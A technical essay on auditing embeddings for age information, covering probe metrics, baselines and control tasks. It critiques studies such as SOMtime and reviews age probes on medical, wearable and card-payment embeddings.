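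The usual scores measure different things. Suppose five people are aged 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and a probe predicts 44, 46, 47, 49 and 52. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation, which compares people's positions in the two lists and ignores the values, is 1. The mean error is 16.4 years, hardly better than the 18 years from guessing 50 for everyone. R² compares the squared errors with those from guessing the mean:

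R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)² = 1 − 1,746 / 2,250 = 0.22

Here a is a person's true age and ā is the mean age. R² can be negative on new people if the probe does worse than guessing the mean. Rank correlation measures an age gradient well when the scale of the predictions doesn't matter. Mean error better shows how closely someone could guess a customer's age.

A mean error in years is hard to interpret without knowing the range of ages. If ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, guessing 50 for everyone gives an average error of 15 years. If they run only from 40 to 70, guessing 55 gives 7.5. A probe with an error of 6 years is impressive in the first population and nearly useless in the second. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, deals with this by reporting the reduction in error:

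1 − (error of the probe / error of the same probe trained on shuffled targets)

If the shuffled probe does about as well as guessing the middle, the reduction is 0.60 in the first population and 0.20 in the second. R² also depends on the range of ages, so adding very young and very old people raises it even if the probe's errors stay the same size.

For age bands, AUC has an advantage over accuracy because it doesn't depend on the bands' relative sizes. Accuracy can be high merely because most people belong to one band.

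### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe with many weights can fit its training data even when the embedding contains no information about age. If an analyst fits an ordinary regression to 1,500 people with random ages and 768 embedding values each, the expected R² is 768 / 1,499, or 0.51, on those same people and zero or below on new people. Only scores on new people are therefore evidence that an embedding encodes age.

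The test set must contain only people who are not in the training set, because embeddings often carry enough information to identify individuals. If one of a patient's X-rays is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can match the second image to the patient and output the age it was trained on. Sourget and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same split.

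Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by this kind of memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's embeddings. They also created a control task, in which every word got a random part of speech and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe could do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap of 26.0 points that they call selectivity. A neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence of what the embeddings encode. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1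 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to this problem. A control task for age would give each person a random age and use it for all of that person's recordings. If the training and test sets share no people, no probe can beat chance on this task, because the test group's random ages are unrelated to anything in the training set. Splitting by person therefore prevents this kind of memorising. The control task is most useful when an auditor inherits a result without knowing how the data was split.

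Shuffling the ages, refitting the probe and scoring it again shows what score to expect when there is no signal. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* averages ten shuffles. Ten are enough for a baseline but not for a strict significance test, because a real score that beats all ten still has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. A thousand shuffles can bring it down to 0.001. *Probing with Noise* (2022) also trains the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each class is. It repeats the whole procedure 50 times because a probe's score varies with its random starting point.

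An untrained encoder is another baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from encoders with random weights, because these encoders still pass on a scrambled version of their input. If a probe does better on a trained encoder than on an untrained one, training has made the attribute easier to read. This comparison matters less for a fairness audit, since a head can use age in an embedding whether training added it or failed to remove it.

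None of these checks rules out the possibility that a probe is relying on a feature correlated with age. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports experiments in which the embedding lacked the feature that defined a concept but contained another that correlated with it. Probes for the missing concept still did better than chance, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. Similarly, a probe could predict age from an X-ray embedding whose only information about ageing was the presence of pacemakers and enlarged hearts. The embedding would still encode age in the sense that matters for proxies, because the head could use those features to make different predictions for older patients. But the probe would not show whether there was conditional leakage, which is age signal that remains among patients with the same diagnosis.

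### An accuracy of 72% that is hardly better than guessing

The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports on a week-long study group with the payments company Mastercard. Participants had synthetic records of a million customers, with 20 features describing each customer's spending. They trained an XGBoost classifier to predict whether a customer was above or below 40, and another classifier to predict sex. The classifiers used raw features rather than embeddings, but a probe's results need the same scrutiny.

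Always guessing the larger age group would have been right for 72.09% of the customers in the test (143,612 of 199,223). The age classifier was right for 72.13%, only 0.04 percentage points more, but the Alan Turing Institute presents its accuracy as a sign of strong dependence between age and spending.

| | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 72.13% | 59.64% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger group | 72.09% | 55.58% |
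| Share of the larger group identified correctly | 99.7% | 75.2% |
| Share of the smaller group identified correctly | 0.9% | 40.2% |
| Average of the two shares | 50.3% | 57.7% |

The age classifier was right about 88 more customers than a constant guess, which puts everyone in the same group. It correctly identified only 519 of the 55,611 people in the smaller age group. The sex classifier was less accurate but improved much more on a constant guess, classifying 7,770 more customers correctly.

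Even so, the features contained some information about age. The classifier assigned 950 customers to the smaller group and was right about 519 of them (55%). Because that group makes up 28% of the population, picking 950 customers at random would have found about 265 of its members. But the classifier was rarely confident enough to predict the smaller group. An AUC would have better measured how well the features predict age, because it uses the ranking of all the customers and doesn't depend on a cut-off. The participants describe how to shuffle the labels and retrain for comparison, but they report no such test for age. That test would have shown that a classifier could reach about 72% accuracy without any information about age.

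### How far 13 detection methods agree

Any one method can fail, so an auditor might run many and count how often they agree. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tried this with a software package for finding demographic signals in medical embeddings. They applied 13 methods to about 2,000 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, using seven encoders, and to about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, using four. For age, they split patients into two groups at age 60.

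They also tested the methods on synthetic embeddings that contained no group signal. Three methods falsely detected one every time: one that looks for a direction of bias with PCA, one that searches for small sets of inputs sufficient for a prediction, and a check of demographic parity. A fourth, which analyses frequency patterns, did so once embeddings reached 512 dimensions. Many real embeddings are longer, and those from RAD-DINO, an encoder built for X-rays, have 768. The table shows how many methods flagged age with and without these four.

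| X-rays and encoders | All 13 methods | Without the three that always flag | Also without the frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, five general-purpose encoders | 7 of 13 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP | 6 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, RAD-DINO and two general-purpose encoders | 5 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, MedSigLIP | 5 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

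Only a few methods remain of the near-majority that seemed to agree. In three of the four MIMIC-CXR cases, the only one left is a clustering method that flagged age for every encoder in both collections. The other remaining flags come from equalized odds and from an analysis of combined groups such as older women. Cajas and colleagues class both as fairness measures, so counting them mixes evidence that embeddings encode age with evidence of disparity.

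Dropping the frequency method may be too strict, because a method that gives false alarms on synthetic data does not always give them on real data. For example, a geometric method flagged every empty synthetic dataset with 256 or more dimensions but never flagged the real X-ray embeddings.

The probe did not flag age for any encoder. This seems to contradict Sourget and colleagues, whose probes predicted age from other encoders' embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images with AUCs of up to 0.87. The two studies used different age groups and encoders, and 1,500 images are few for fitting a probe to 768 numbers. The threshold may also matter, since Cajas and colleagues mention 70% accuracy as a sign of high risk. With two groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of 68%, so a probe could predict age far better than chance and still fall below 70%.

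Turning scores into yes-or-no flags also hides differences between attributes. For each encoder, exactly the same methods flagged age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to their fixed thresholds and do not conclude that the embeddings encode age and race alike. A probe's AUC or R² on new patients, reported next to the same score for shuffled ages, would have distinguished age from race.

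## Can an audit find an age ordering without training on age labels?

An auditor trains a probe on people whose ages are already known. Bingham and colleagues argue that a probe therefore tests only whether someone could extract age by trying. They wanted to know whether age would become a main axis of an embedding when nobody was looking for it, which they call "ambient leakage". Their method, SOMtime, builds an embedding from survey answers or census records without using ages. For Canadians who answered 22 questions about morals, they report that one of the embedding's three coordinates has a rank correlation of 0.85 with age. That is remarkably high for such questions, and probably too high to hold for individual people.

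### How SOMtime turns answers into three coordinates

A self-organising map is a grid of units, each holding a list of numbers in the same format as a record. If a survey has 22 questions, each unit holds 22 numbers, like the answers of an imaginary respondent. Training takes one real record x at a time and finds the unit whose numbers are closest to it, the best-matching unit. It then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the record:

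wⱼ ← wⱼ + α·h(c, j)·(x − wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the list held by unit j, c is the best-matching unit and α is the learning rate. The function h equals 1 at the best-matching unit and falls towards 0 further away on the grid. Bingham and colleagues set α to 0.75 and the width of h to 0.7. If the best-matching unit holds a 2 for some question and the respondent answered 6, its value moves three quarters of the way to 6, which is 5. If h has the usual bell shape and its width is in grid steps, an adjacent unit moves 27% of the way from its own value to the answer, and a unit two steps away moves about 1%. After many records, neighbouring units hold similar answers, so people who answer alike tend to be placed near one another on the grid.

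The first two coordinates of a person's embedding are the grid position of their best-matching unit. The third is the distance between the person's answers and that unit's numbers:

z = minⱼ ‖x − wⱼ‖

This distance is small if the map contains a near copy of the person's answers and large if the answers are unusual. Bingham and colleagues report the correlation between age and z, not between age and position on the grid. This is odd because, for z to rank people by age, answers would have to become steadily more unusual, or steadily less so, from youth to old age. They attribute the result to the way the map places similar records together, but that placement concerns the first two coordinates, not z.

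### The survey and census tests

The first dataset is the World Values Survey. *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a language-model benchmark built from the survey, reports that the latest wave included 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. Some of the 22 questions concern the values people would pass on to a child. Bingham and colleagues trained a separate map for each of five countries and withheld age. In Canada, the average correlation between an answer and age was only −0.09.

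The second dataset comes from the US Current Population Surveys of 1994 and 1995 and has 299,285 records with 40 columns. Bingham and colleagues withheld age, income and capital gains, and dropped columns that were hard to turn into numbers. They also dropped columns that correlated more strongly with age and income, because these would have made the task trivial. After they removed incomplete records, 25 columns and 27,024 records remained. Identifying the columns that correlated with age required known ages, which an auditor without labels would not have.

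The table shows the rank correlations with age from the February 2026 paper, ignoring signs. For each of the other methods, it gives the correlation for the best single coordinate.

| Data | People | PCA | UMAP | t-SNE | Autoencoder | SOMtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4,018 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Romania | 3,200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Germany | 1,528 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
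| China | 3,036 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| United States | 2,609 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| US census | 27,024 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |

SOMtime also reached 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains in the census data. No other method exceeded 0.35 for age.

The other methods' embeddings can encode age despite their low scores. The largest autoencoder compressed the 22 answers into 22 numbers and rebuilt them almost perfectly, so its embedding must contain nearly everything the answers reveal about age. Its best coordinate still reached only 0.34 in Canada, because the information was spread over several coordinates, which a head or a probe would combine. The table therefore measures only whether age lines up with one coordinate, not whether the embedding encodes age. Bingham and colleagues also say they used 50 dimensions for PCA, which must be a mistake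 because PCA cannot produce more than 22 components from 22 questions.

SOMtime doesn't remove the need for age labels either. Training uses none, but the correlations in the table do. An auditor with no ages could not tell whether a coordinate represented age, religiosity or a habit of choosing the middle answer. An auditor with enough ages to identify the coordinate can usually train a probe as well. Bingham and colleagues regard the two as complementary, with a probe measuring how much age information someone could extract and SOMtime measuring whether age is a dominant feature. However, to show that age is dominant, they would have to compare it with non-sensitive attributes, which they leave to future work.

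SOMtime also makes its own embedding from raw records. A high score would show that an embedding with an age axis can arise without age labels, but it would not show that a bank's or hospital's existing embedding has one. To check that, an auditor could train a map on the existing embedding instead of on raw data.

### Structured leakage and group averages

Bingham and colleagues use the term structured leakage for a withheld attribute that lines up with an axis of an embedding, rather than one that only a trained classifier could extract. They connect this to fairness with a formula for the gap between two groups.

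Let A be 1 for older people and 0 for younger people, and let p be the share who are older. The coordinate z has standard deviation σ, and its averages in the two groups are μ₁ and μ₀. The average of A·z is pμ₁, because younger people contribute nothing to it. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages gives the covariance:

cov(A, z) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The standard deviation of A is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

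|μ₁ − μ₀| = |r|σ / √(p(1 − p))

If z's correlation with group membership is at least 0.8 and the two groups are the same size, their average z values differ by at least 0.8σ / 0.5, or 1.6σ. This formula doesn't work with the correlation between z and age in years. If age and z are both bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.8, splitting people at the median age reduces the correlation to 0.64 and the gap to about 1.3σ. A rank correlation such as 0.85 can't be used in the formula either. The ordinary correlation for Canada was 0.75, which would give a gap of about 1.2σ with the same split.

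If two groups have different averages, some decision rule violates demographic parity. The difference between the averages equals the difference between the groups' shares above a cut-off, added up over all possible cut-offs. The shares must therefore differ at some cut-off, and a rule that approves everyone above that cut-off approves the groups at different rates.

Not every rule does. A head might not use z at all, just as the grocer's delivery offer did not use the coordinate that rose with age. A head can also use z and still select equal shares. Suppose the two groups are equally large and have bell-shaped score distributions, with older people averaging 0.8σ above the overall average, younger people averaging 0.8σ below it, and a standard deviation of 0.6σ within each group. The correlation between score and age group is then exactly 0.8. A rule that selects everyone more than 0.8σ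 above the overall average picks 50% of older people and 0.4% of younger ones. A rule that selects everyone within 0.8σ of the overall average picks 49.6% of each group.

Bingham and colleagues go further and treat leakage and unfairness as equivalent. The example above contradicts the claim that leakage implies unfairness, unless an embedding counts as unfair whenever some rule based on it would violate parity. By that definition, almost any useful embedding of people is unfair, including one used only to schedule deliveries.

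An embedding without leakage can still be unfair. Even if the embedding z has the same distribution in both age groups, error rates can differ. If "without leakage" means only that scores don't correlate with age group, selection rates can differ too. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 2 among younger people and 1 among older people. The correlation with age group is zero, yet a cut-off of 2 selects 16% of the younger group and 2% of the older one.

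The claim is more plausible for methods that compare people on all coordinates at once, such as clustering or lookalike modelling, because the developer doesn't choose which coordinates matter. But z's influence still depends on its scale. The Canadian grid is 441 units wide, so a distance that varies by a few points would barely affect the clusters unless the developer rescaled it. Bingham and colleagues write in their abstract that clusters of SOMtime embeddings are demographically skewed, but they don't report the age composition of any cluster in the February paper.

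### Why 0.85 is hard to believe

The coordinate z contains no information about a person beyond their answers and the finished map, so it cannot predict age better than the best possible model that uses those answers and learns from known ages.

To see why, let m(x) be the average age of all people who would give the answers x. No prediction from the answers has a smaller average squared error. The remainder, a − m(x), averages zero for every set of answers, so it is uncorrelated with anything calculated from them. Hence cov(z, a) = cov(z, m(x)), and because a covariance cannot exceed the product of two standard deviations,

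|corr(z, a)| ≤ sd(m(x)) / sd(a)

The square of the right-hand side is the share of the variance in age that the best supervised model could explain. The same argument works for rank correlations if we replace ages with their ranks.

A rank correlation of 0.85 implies that 22 answers about morals account for at least 72% of the variance in age ranks. In Canada, the strongest single answer has a correlation of 0.35 with age, which accounts for about 12% of the variance. A model that combined all the answers could do better, especially a nonlinear one, since some opinions may be most common in middle age or may matter only in combination. But Bingham and colleagues report no nonlinear model trained on known ages, so it is unknown how well the answers can predict age.

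Other research on values makes a ceiling of 0.85 seem unlikely. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025), a study led by Andrés Gvirtz, analysed 80,814 people's answers to 20 questions about their values. Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age* that the answers explained about 12% of the variation in age, a correlation of 0.35, even though the researchers used machine-learning models as well as traditional statistics. A correlation of 0.85 would mean explaining about 72%, six times as much. The questions were different, and the sample consisted mostly of younger American adults, which would lower the figure, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a sixfold gap. *ExpertIVS* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested how well language models could infer people's characteristics from descriptions of their values, and they did poorly on age, with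 an accuracy of 10% in Kenya.

### How many points are behind the correlation?

The p-values in the February paper suggest an explanation. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. For a given correlation, it shrinks quickly as the number of data points grows. For a rank correlation of 0.73 among 1,528 Germans, it should be below 10⁻²⁵⁰. Bingham and colleagues report 1.47 × 10⁻¹², which is the value for the same correlation with about 68 data points.

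| Country | Rank correlation | Reported p-value | People | Points that would give this p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.73 | 1.47 × 10⁻¹² | 1,528 | about 68 |
| Romania | 0.59 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,200 | about 76 |
| China | 0.58 | 1.58 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,036 | about 80 |
| United States | 0.52 | 1.51 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,609 | about 104 |

For Canada, the paper reports only that the p-value is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, which fits either reading. The p-values for PCA match the full samples. SOMtime's correlations may therefore come from several dozen points, each summarizing many people, while those of the other methods come from individuals. The paper describes the SOMtime axis in two ways, as the coordinate z and as the longest path through a graph. The second description would allow this, because such a path would have far fewer points than the survey has people.

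Averaging could easily produce a correlation of 0.85. If z has a correlation of ρ with age among individuals, and the analyst averages z over the m people of each age, the correlation between age and those averages is about

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m)

If the 4,018 Canadians were spread evenly over 73 years of age, there would be about 55 people at each age. Averaging the people at each age would then raise a correlation of 0.21 among individuals to 0.85 among the averages. PCA's best coordinate reached 0.22 among individuals in the same data, so averaging alone might explain SOMtime's whole advantage in Canada. This is a conjecture about what Bingham and colleagues did, but some difference of this kind must explain the p-values, unless the p-values are wrong.

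The census figures don't fit individual people either. Bingham and colleagues trained one map and used the same coordinate, z, for all three withheld attributes, so z is supposed to have a rank correlation of 0.83 with age and 0.69 with income. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, so these angles are 34 and 46 degrees. Age and income, with signs flipped if necessary, can then be at most 80 degrees apart, and their correlation must be at least 0.17 in size. The paper reports −0.11. No single coordinate could have both correlations across the same people unless −0.11 is an ordinary correlation and the ranks are more closely related, which they may be. The paper doesn't specify which kind of correlation it is.

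### A map with 48 units per person

Something else about the method could also have raised the score. The ceiling assumes that the answers are the only age-related information that affects z, but the order of the records in the file could also be related to age and affect z.

The maps are extremely large. A common rule of thumb, given in the documentation of the software *Package tf2-som*, is that the whole grid should contain 5√N units for N records, or about 317 units for the Canadian sample. *SOM grid size suggested by Vesanto*, a discussion on a statistics forum, gives the same rule and also mentions a suggestion by Teuvo Kohonen, who invented this type of map, of about 50 records per unit. Bingham and colleagues used a similar formula, 5 × N^0.54, but for each side of the grid, so the Canadian map has about 194,000 units for 4,018 people, or 48 per person. The census map seems to follow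 some other rule, because its reported size implies about 82,000 units, whereas the formula gives 1.5 million.

With so many units, each record can have one almost to itself. Each time a record comes up in training, its best-matching unit moves three quarters of the way towards it, so after several rounds the distance between them is close to zero for nearly every record. The small distances that remain depend partly on how recently each record came up and whether a later one pulled the unit away. If the program goes through the file in order, and that order is related to age because, say, interviewers visited a retirement town last, z could become related to age through the order.

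The neighbourhood width of 0.7 is also a problem if it is measured in grid steps. Each record would then noticeably move only a few of the 194,000 units, leaving distant parts of the map little chance to develop a common order. Developers usually start with a neighbourhood that covers much of the grid and shrink it during training, so that the overall layout forms before the details.

### The order of age groups

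Bingham and colleagues also clustered the three-dimensional embedding and connected the cluster centres into a path, to see whether it went through the age groups in order. The score depends on how many of the links between consecutive groups, such as 25–35 to 35–45, appear in the path. The score was 1.00 for Canada, Romania and Germany, 0.80 for the United States, 0.60 for China and 0.82 for age in the census data.

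They compare these scores with the 1/5!, or 0.8%, chance of guessing the order of five groups. But a path found without labels has no direction, so old to young is also correct, and the chance of a perfect order is 2/120, or 1.7%. Because the score is the share of correct links, an imperfect score should be compared with the share a random path gets right. Four of the ten possible pairs of groups are correct links, and a random path contains four pairs, so it gets 40% of the links right on average and at least three of the four right 15% of the time.

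The scores for China and the United States are not multiples of 0.25, so there may have been six groups, or wrong links may have lowered the score. With six groups, a random path gets at least three of the five links right 20% of the time, so China's 0.60 is weak evidence of an age ordering. Three perfect scores in five countries are much less likely to be due to chance. They suggest that the maps contain some information about age, but not that z can place an individual by age. A cluster centre can average hundreds of people, so a weak tendency is enough to put the centres in order. Bingham and colleagues saw no systematic age structure in the other methods' clusters and so did not run the test on those embeddings, which leaves it unclear how much better SOMtime does.

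### Checks that would settle it

*SOMnibus*, by Bingham, Arussy and Aran, is a workshop version of the same research for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract gives the same maximum of 0.85 under a different name for the method, so it is not an independent confirmation. It puts PCA and UMAP "typically" below 0.23. The SOMtime abstract adds a single exception of 0.31, but the results table also contains a 0.34 for UMAP in the United States. Bingham and colleagues announced the release of their code, but no replication or published reply seems to have appeared.

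Anyone with the survey data could test the result in an afternoon. The most informative check is to train a nonlinear probe, such as a set of decision trees, to predict known ages from the 22 answers, then test it on new people. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with age, that would rule out a correlation of 0.85 among individuals. If the correlation reached 0.85 or more, the survey answers would contain far more information about age than anyone has reported, and SOMtime's figure would be possible.

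The second check is to train the map on half of the respondents, freeze it, and calculate z for each person in the other half. These people have no place in the training order, and correlating age with z person by person would exclude any effect of averaging. The third is to shuffle the records before training and repeat this several times. Bingham and colleagues averaged five runs with different random starting points, and the correlations varied by less than 0.03, but changing the starting point doesn't change the order of the records. If shuffling lowered the correlation, part of the original correlation came from the record order. Testing a map of about 317 units in the same way would show whether the method needs such a large grid.

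## How strongly is age encoded in different kinds of data?

Researchers have fitted age probes to embeddings of CT scans, X-rays, brain recordings, smartwatch data, card payments and film ratings, and the probes nearly always predict age better than guessing. It is harder to tell how much better, because the studies cover different age ranges and some leave out the baseline.

### CT scans of the chest

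CT Foundation is a Google tool that turns a three-dimensional CT scan into an embedding of 1,408 numbers. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) studied embeddings from 12,498 patients in a lung cancer screening trial. They trained a linear regression to predict age from the embeddings of 10,299 patients, then tested it on the rest. The average error was 3.1 years, and the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 3.8 years.

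The 3.8-year error is small partly because the patients' ages varied little. They were all between 55 and 74, with a standard deviation of 5.1 years. Guessing the mean age for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of 5.1 years and, if the ages were roughly bell-shaped, an average error of about 4.1. The probe's R² was therefore 1 − 3.8² / 5.1², or about 0.44. Sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the same embeddings, with an AUC of 0.998.

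Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) report an average error of 2.73 years in a follow-up, *Towards Fair Medical AI*. They used the same embeddings and data split and again fitted a linear regression, so the improvement presumably comes from details of the fitting. When they altered the embeddings to hide age, the error rose to 4.17 years, about the same as guessing the mean. The error with the unaltered embeddings was therefore about a third lower than guessing the mean would give.

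### A chest X-ray model and three radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how well CheXzero and three radiologists could identify age, sex and race from chest X-rays. CheXzero is one of the six image-and-text models that Sourget and colleagues probed. Yang, Liu and colleagues chose 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by age, sex and race, and fitted a logistic regression to the model's frozen embeddings. The radiologists, who each had more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, picked an age band, a sex and a race for every image.

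The probe reached an AUC of 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40, 0.92 for women and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and hardly better than chance on race.

The comparison favours the model. The probe was trained on X-rays labelled with patients' ages, while the radiologists had no practice at the task and did not know how many patients were in each age band. One of the five bands they chose from was under 18, although MIMIC-CXR has no patients that young. They also gave a single answer per image, whereas the probe gave a graded score. If their AUCs were calculated from those single answers, that alone would lower them. For a bell-shaped score, an AUC of 0.94 drops to about 0.86 when a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no, so a radiologist who judged age exactly as well as the probe might have scored only 0.86. Radiologists also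 rarely need to estimate age, because it is in the patient's record. The study is good evidence that X-rays contain age information that radiologists don't normally use, but weaker evidence that they could not learn to use it.

Yang and colleagues also predicted age without training a probe. They compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of several sentences, such as one stating that the patient is between 18 and 40, and chose the closest. The AUCs were lower than the probe's but still above chance for most groups. This method works only for encoders trained on images and text together.

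Sourget and colleagues' linear probe had reached an AUC of only 0.76 for age, using the same model's embeddings of images from the same collection. The choice of age groups probably explains much of the gap. The 0.94 AUC is for the youngest adults, who have a neighbouring age band on only one side, and the 480 images were split equally among the bands.

### Brain scans

In *BrainG3N*, Gulluk, Van Criekinge and Gevaert (2026) hid 70% of each brain MRI scan and trained an encoder to reconstruct the missing parts. Their dataset contains 35,309 scans of 17,399 people aged 5 to 98. They fitted linear probes to the embeddings from their own encoder and three earlier ones, keeping all of a person's scans on the same side of each split.

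| Encoder | Average error in age (years) | AUC, sex |
|---|---|---|
| BrainG3N | 4.43 | 0.967 |
| BrainIAC | 7.33 | 0.787 |
| BrainSegFounder | 8.90 | 0.793 |
| MedicalNet | 12.54 | 0.613 |

An error of 4.43 years over such a wide range of ages is a much stronger result than an error of 2.73 years among people aged 55 to 74. On real scans, an age probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with true ages. BrainG3N had an advantage over the other models because Gulluk and colleagues had trained it on the same collection of scans they used for the comparison. The training used no age labels, but it had already adapted BrainG3N to those scanners and people.

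The collection also combines 18 cohorts, some from research on dementia and others from research on child development. A probe that identifies the cohort can predict a person's age fairly well without detecting ageing. Suppose there were two cohorts of equal size, one of 10-year-olds and one of 75-year-olds. Predicting the overall mean would be wrong by more than 30 years for everyone, while a probe that could only tell the two cohorts' scanners apart would be almost exactly right. Splitting the data by person doesn't prevent this. A better baseline would predict the average age of each person's cohort.

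Scanners leave a strong trace in the images. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, studied scans from ABIDE-I, a collection made for autism research at several hospitals and universities. He shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 values and, without using an encoder, could predict which of six sites it came from with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He could predict age from the same grids with an R² of only 0.07. Unlike Rahbar, Gulluk and colleagues aligned their scans, removed the skull and corrected uneven brightness, so the scanner may have left a weaker trace in their data.

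Rahbar then probed three networks with the same architecture at five depths, using 546 people. Age was clearest in the middle of the networks, where the probe reached an R² of 0.36 on BrainSegFounder, which had learned from about 41,000 unlabelled brain scans, and 0.43 on a copy with random weights. The training had not made age easier to read, but all the probes for age, sex and diagnosis were fairly weak, and Rahbar warns that the test might have missed a real benefit from training. At the last layer, which developers reuse most often, the R² for age was between 0.02 and 0.13. An auditor who probes only one layer could therefore badly misjudge what a network encodes.

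However, an untrained network does not always preserve information about age. Rahbar used functional MRI, which records brain activity, to calculate how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together. These correlations predicted age with an R² of 0.51, but after they had passed through a few random layers, the R² was almost zero.

Age can also be predicted from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *STST-JEPA* (2026) reports an average error of 3.06 years and an R² of 0.85 for an encoder trained without labels, compared with an error of 10.09 years for guessing the mean. The 3,367 evaluation sessions came from two datasets, one mainly of children, whose ages are easier to predict from EEG. On the other dataset alone, the error was 4.82 years and R² was 0.65. Both errors are somewhat optimistic, because they come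 from validation data and the 3.06 figure is the best the model reached at any point in training.

### Smartwatches and phones

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes another Apple encoder, trained on data about what people do over a week instead of the Apple Watch pulse recordings that Abbaspourazad and colleagues used. Its inputs are 27 hourly measures that Apple devices calculate from sensor data, including step count, walking speed, stairs climbed and resting heart rate. The training data covered 161,855 people and about 2.5 billion hours. The contrastive loss treated two weeks from the same person as a matching pair.

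The researchers fitted linear probes to embeddings from this encoder and the earlier pulse encoder. As a baseline, they used only the mean and standard deviation of each of the 27 measures.

| Input to the probe | Average error in age (years) | AUC, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Means and standard deviations | 7.89 | 0.931 |
| Behavioural embedding | 3.67 | 0.999 |
| Pulse embedding | 2.89 | 0.997 |
| Both embeddings | 2.46 | 0.999 |

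The behavioural encoder had less than half the baseline's error, so it must have captured a good deal of information about age that averages miss. Combining it with the pulse encoder reduced the error further, which suggests that the two embeddings contain partly different information.

But age information entered this experiment in two ways before anyone fitted the final probes. One was through Apple's formulas, which use the wearer's age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measures, so the encoder may have partly recovered ages that Apple had used as inputs. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable because they use age prediction mainly to check the embeddings. The baseline used the same 27 measures, so the formulas can't explain the whole gap between it and the encoder unless the encoder was much better at recovering age from those measures.

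They also used age to choose the encoder, although the training loss contained no ages. They trained nine combinations of input format and network, then further developed the one whose embeddings best predicted age. They later added the people from that comparison to the final test set. Age is a common benchmark in this field because it predicts many health conditions, so developers may often favour encoders that capture it well.

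The label "behavioural" is also imprecise, because the measures include blood oxygen, body mass and heart rate variability, which describe the body at least as much as behaviour. Wang and colleagues' encoder uses wrist movement, which is closer to behaviour alone, and its best R² for age was 0.55.

### Card payments

In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) compared ways of turning card transactions into embeddings, using a public dataset of 50,000 clients of the Russian bank Sber. For each method, they trained a set of decision trees to predict a client's age group from the embeddings, then tested it on held-out clients.

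| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, age group |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of clients | 0.432 |
| Contrastive prediction of future events | 0.602 |
| Hand-made summary statistics | 0.629 |
| Matching slices of the same client's history (CoLES) | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuned language model (TALLRec) | 0.659 |
| LATTE | 0.665 |

LATTE, the new method, uses no age labels at any stage. It starts from a CoLES encoder. A language model then writes a short description of a client's habits from a few statistics, such as how often they pay and in what kinds of shop. Further training moves the embedding of the client's transactions closer to the embedding of that description.

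The paper doesn't report the number of age groups or the chance accuracy. Babaev and colleagues, who developed CoLES, used four age groups in what appears to be the same dataset, and their accuracy of 63.9% is close to the 64.4% here. With four equal groups, chance accuracy would be 25%. Even if the groups are unequal, the largest probably contains no more than about 43% of clients, because otherwise always guessing that group would have been more accurate than a classifier that used only the descriptions.

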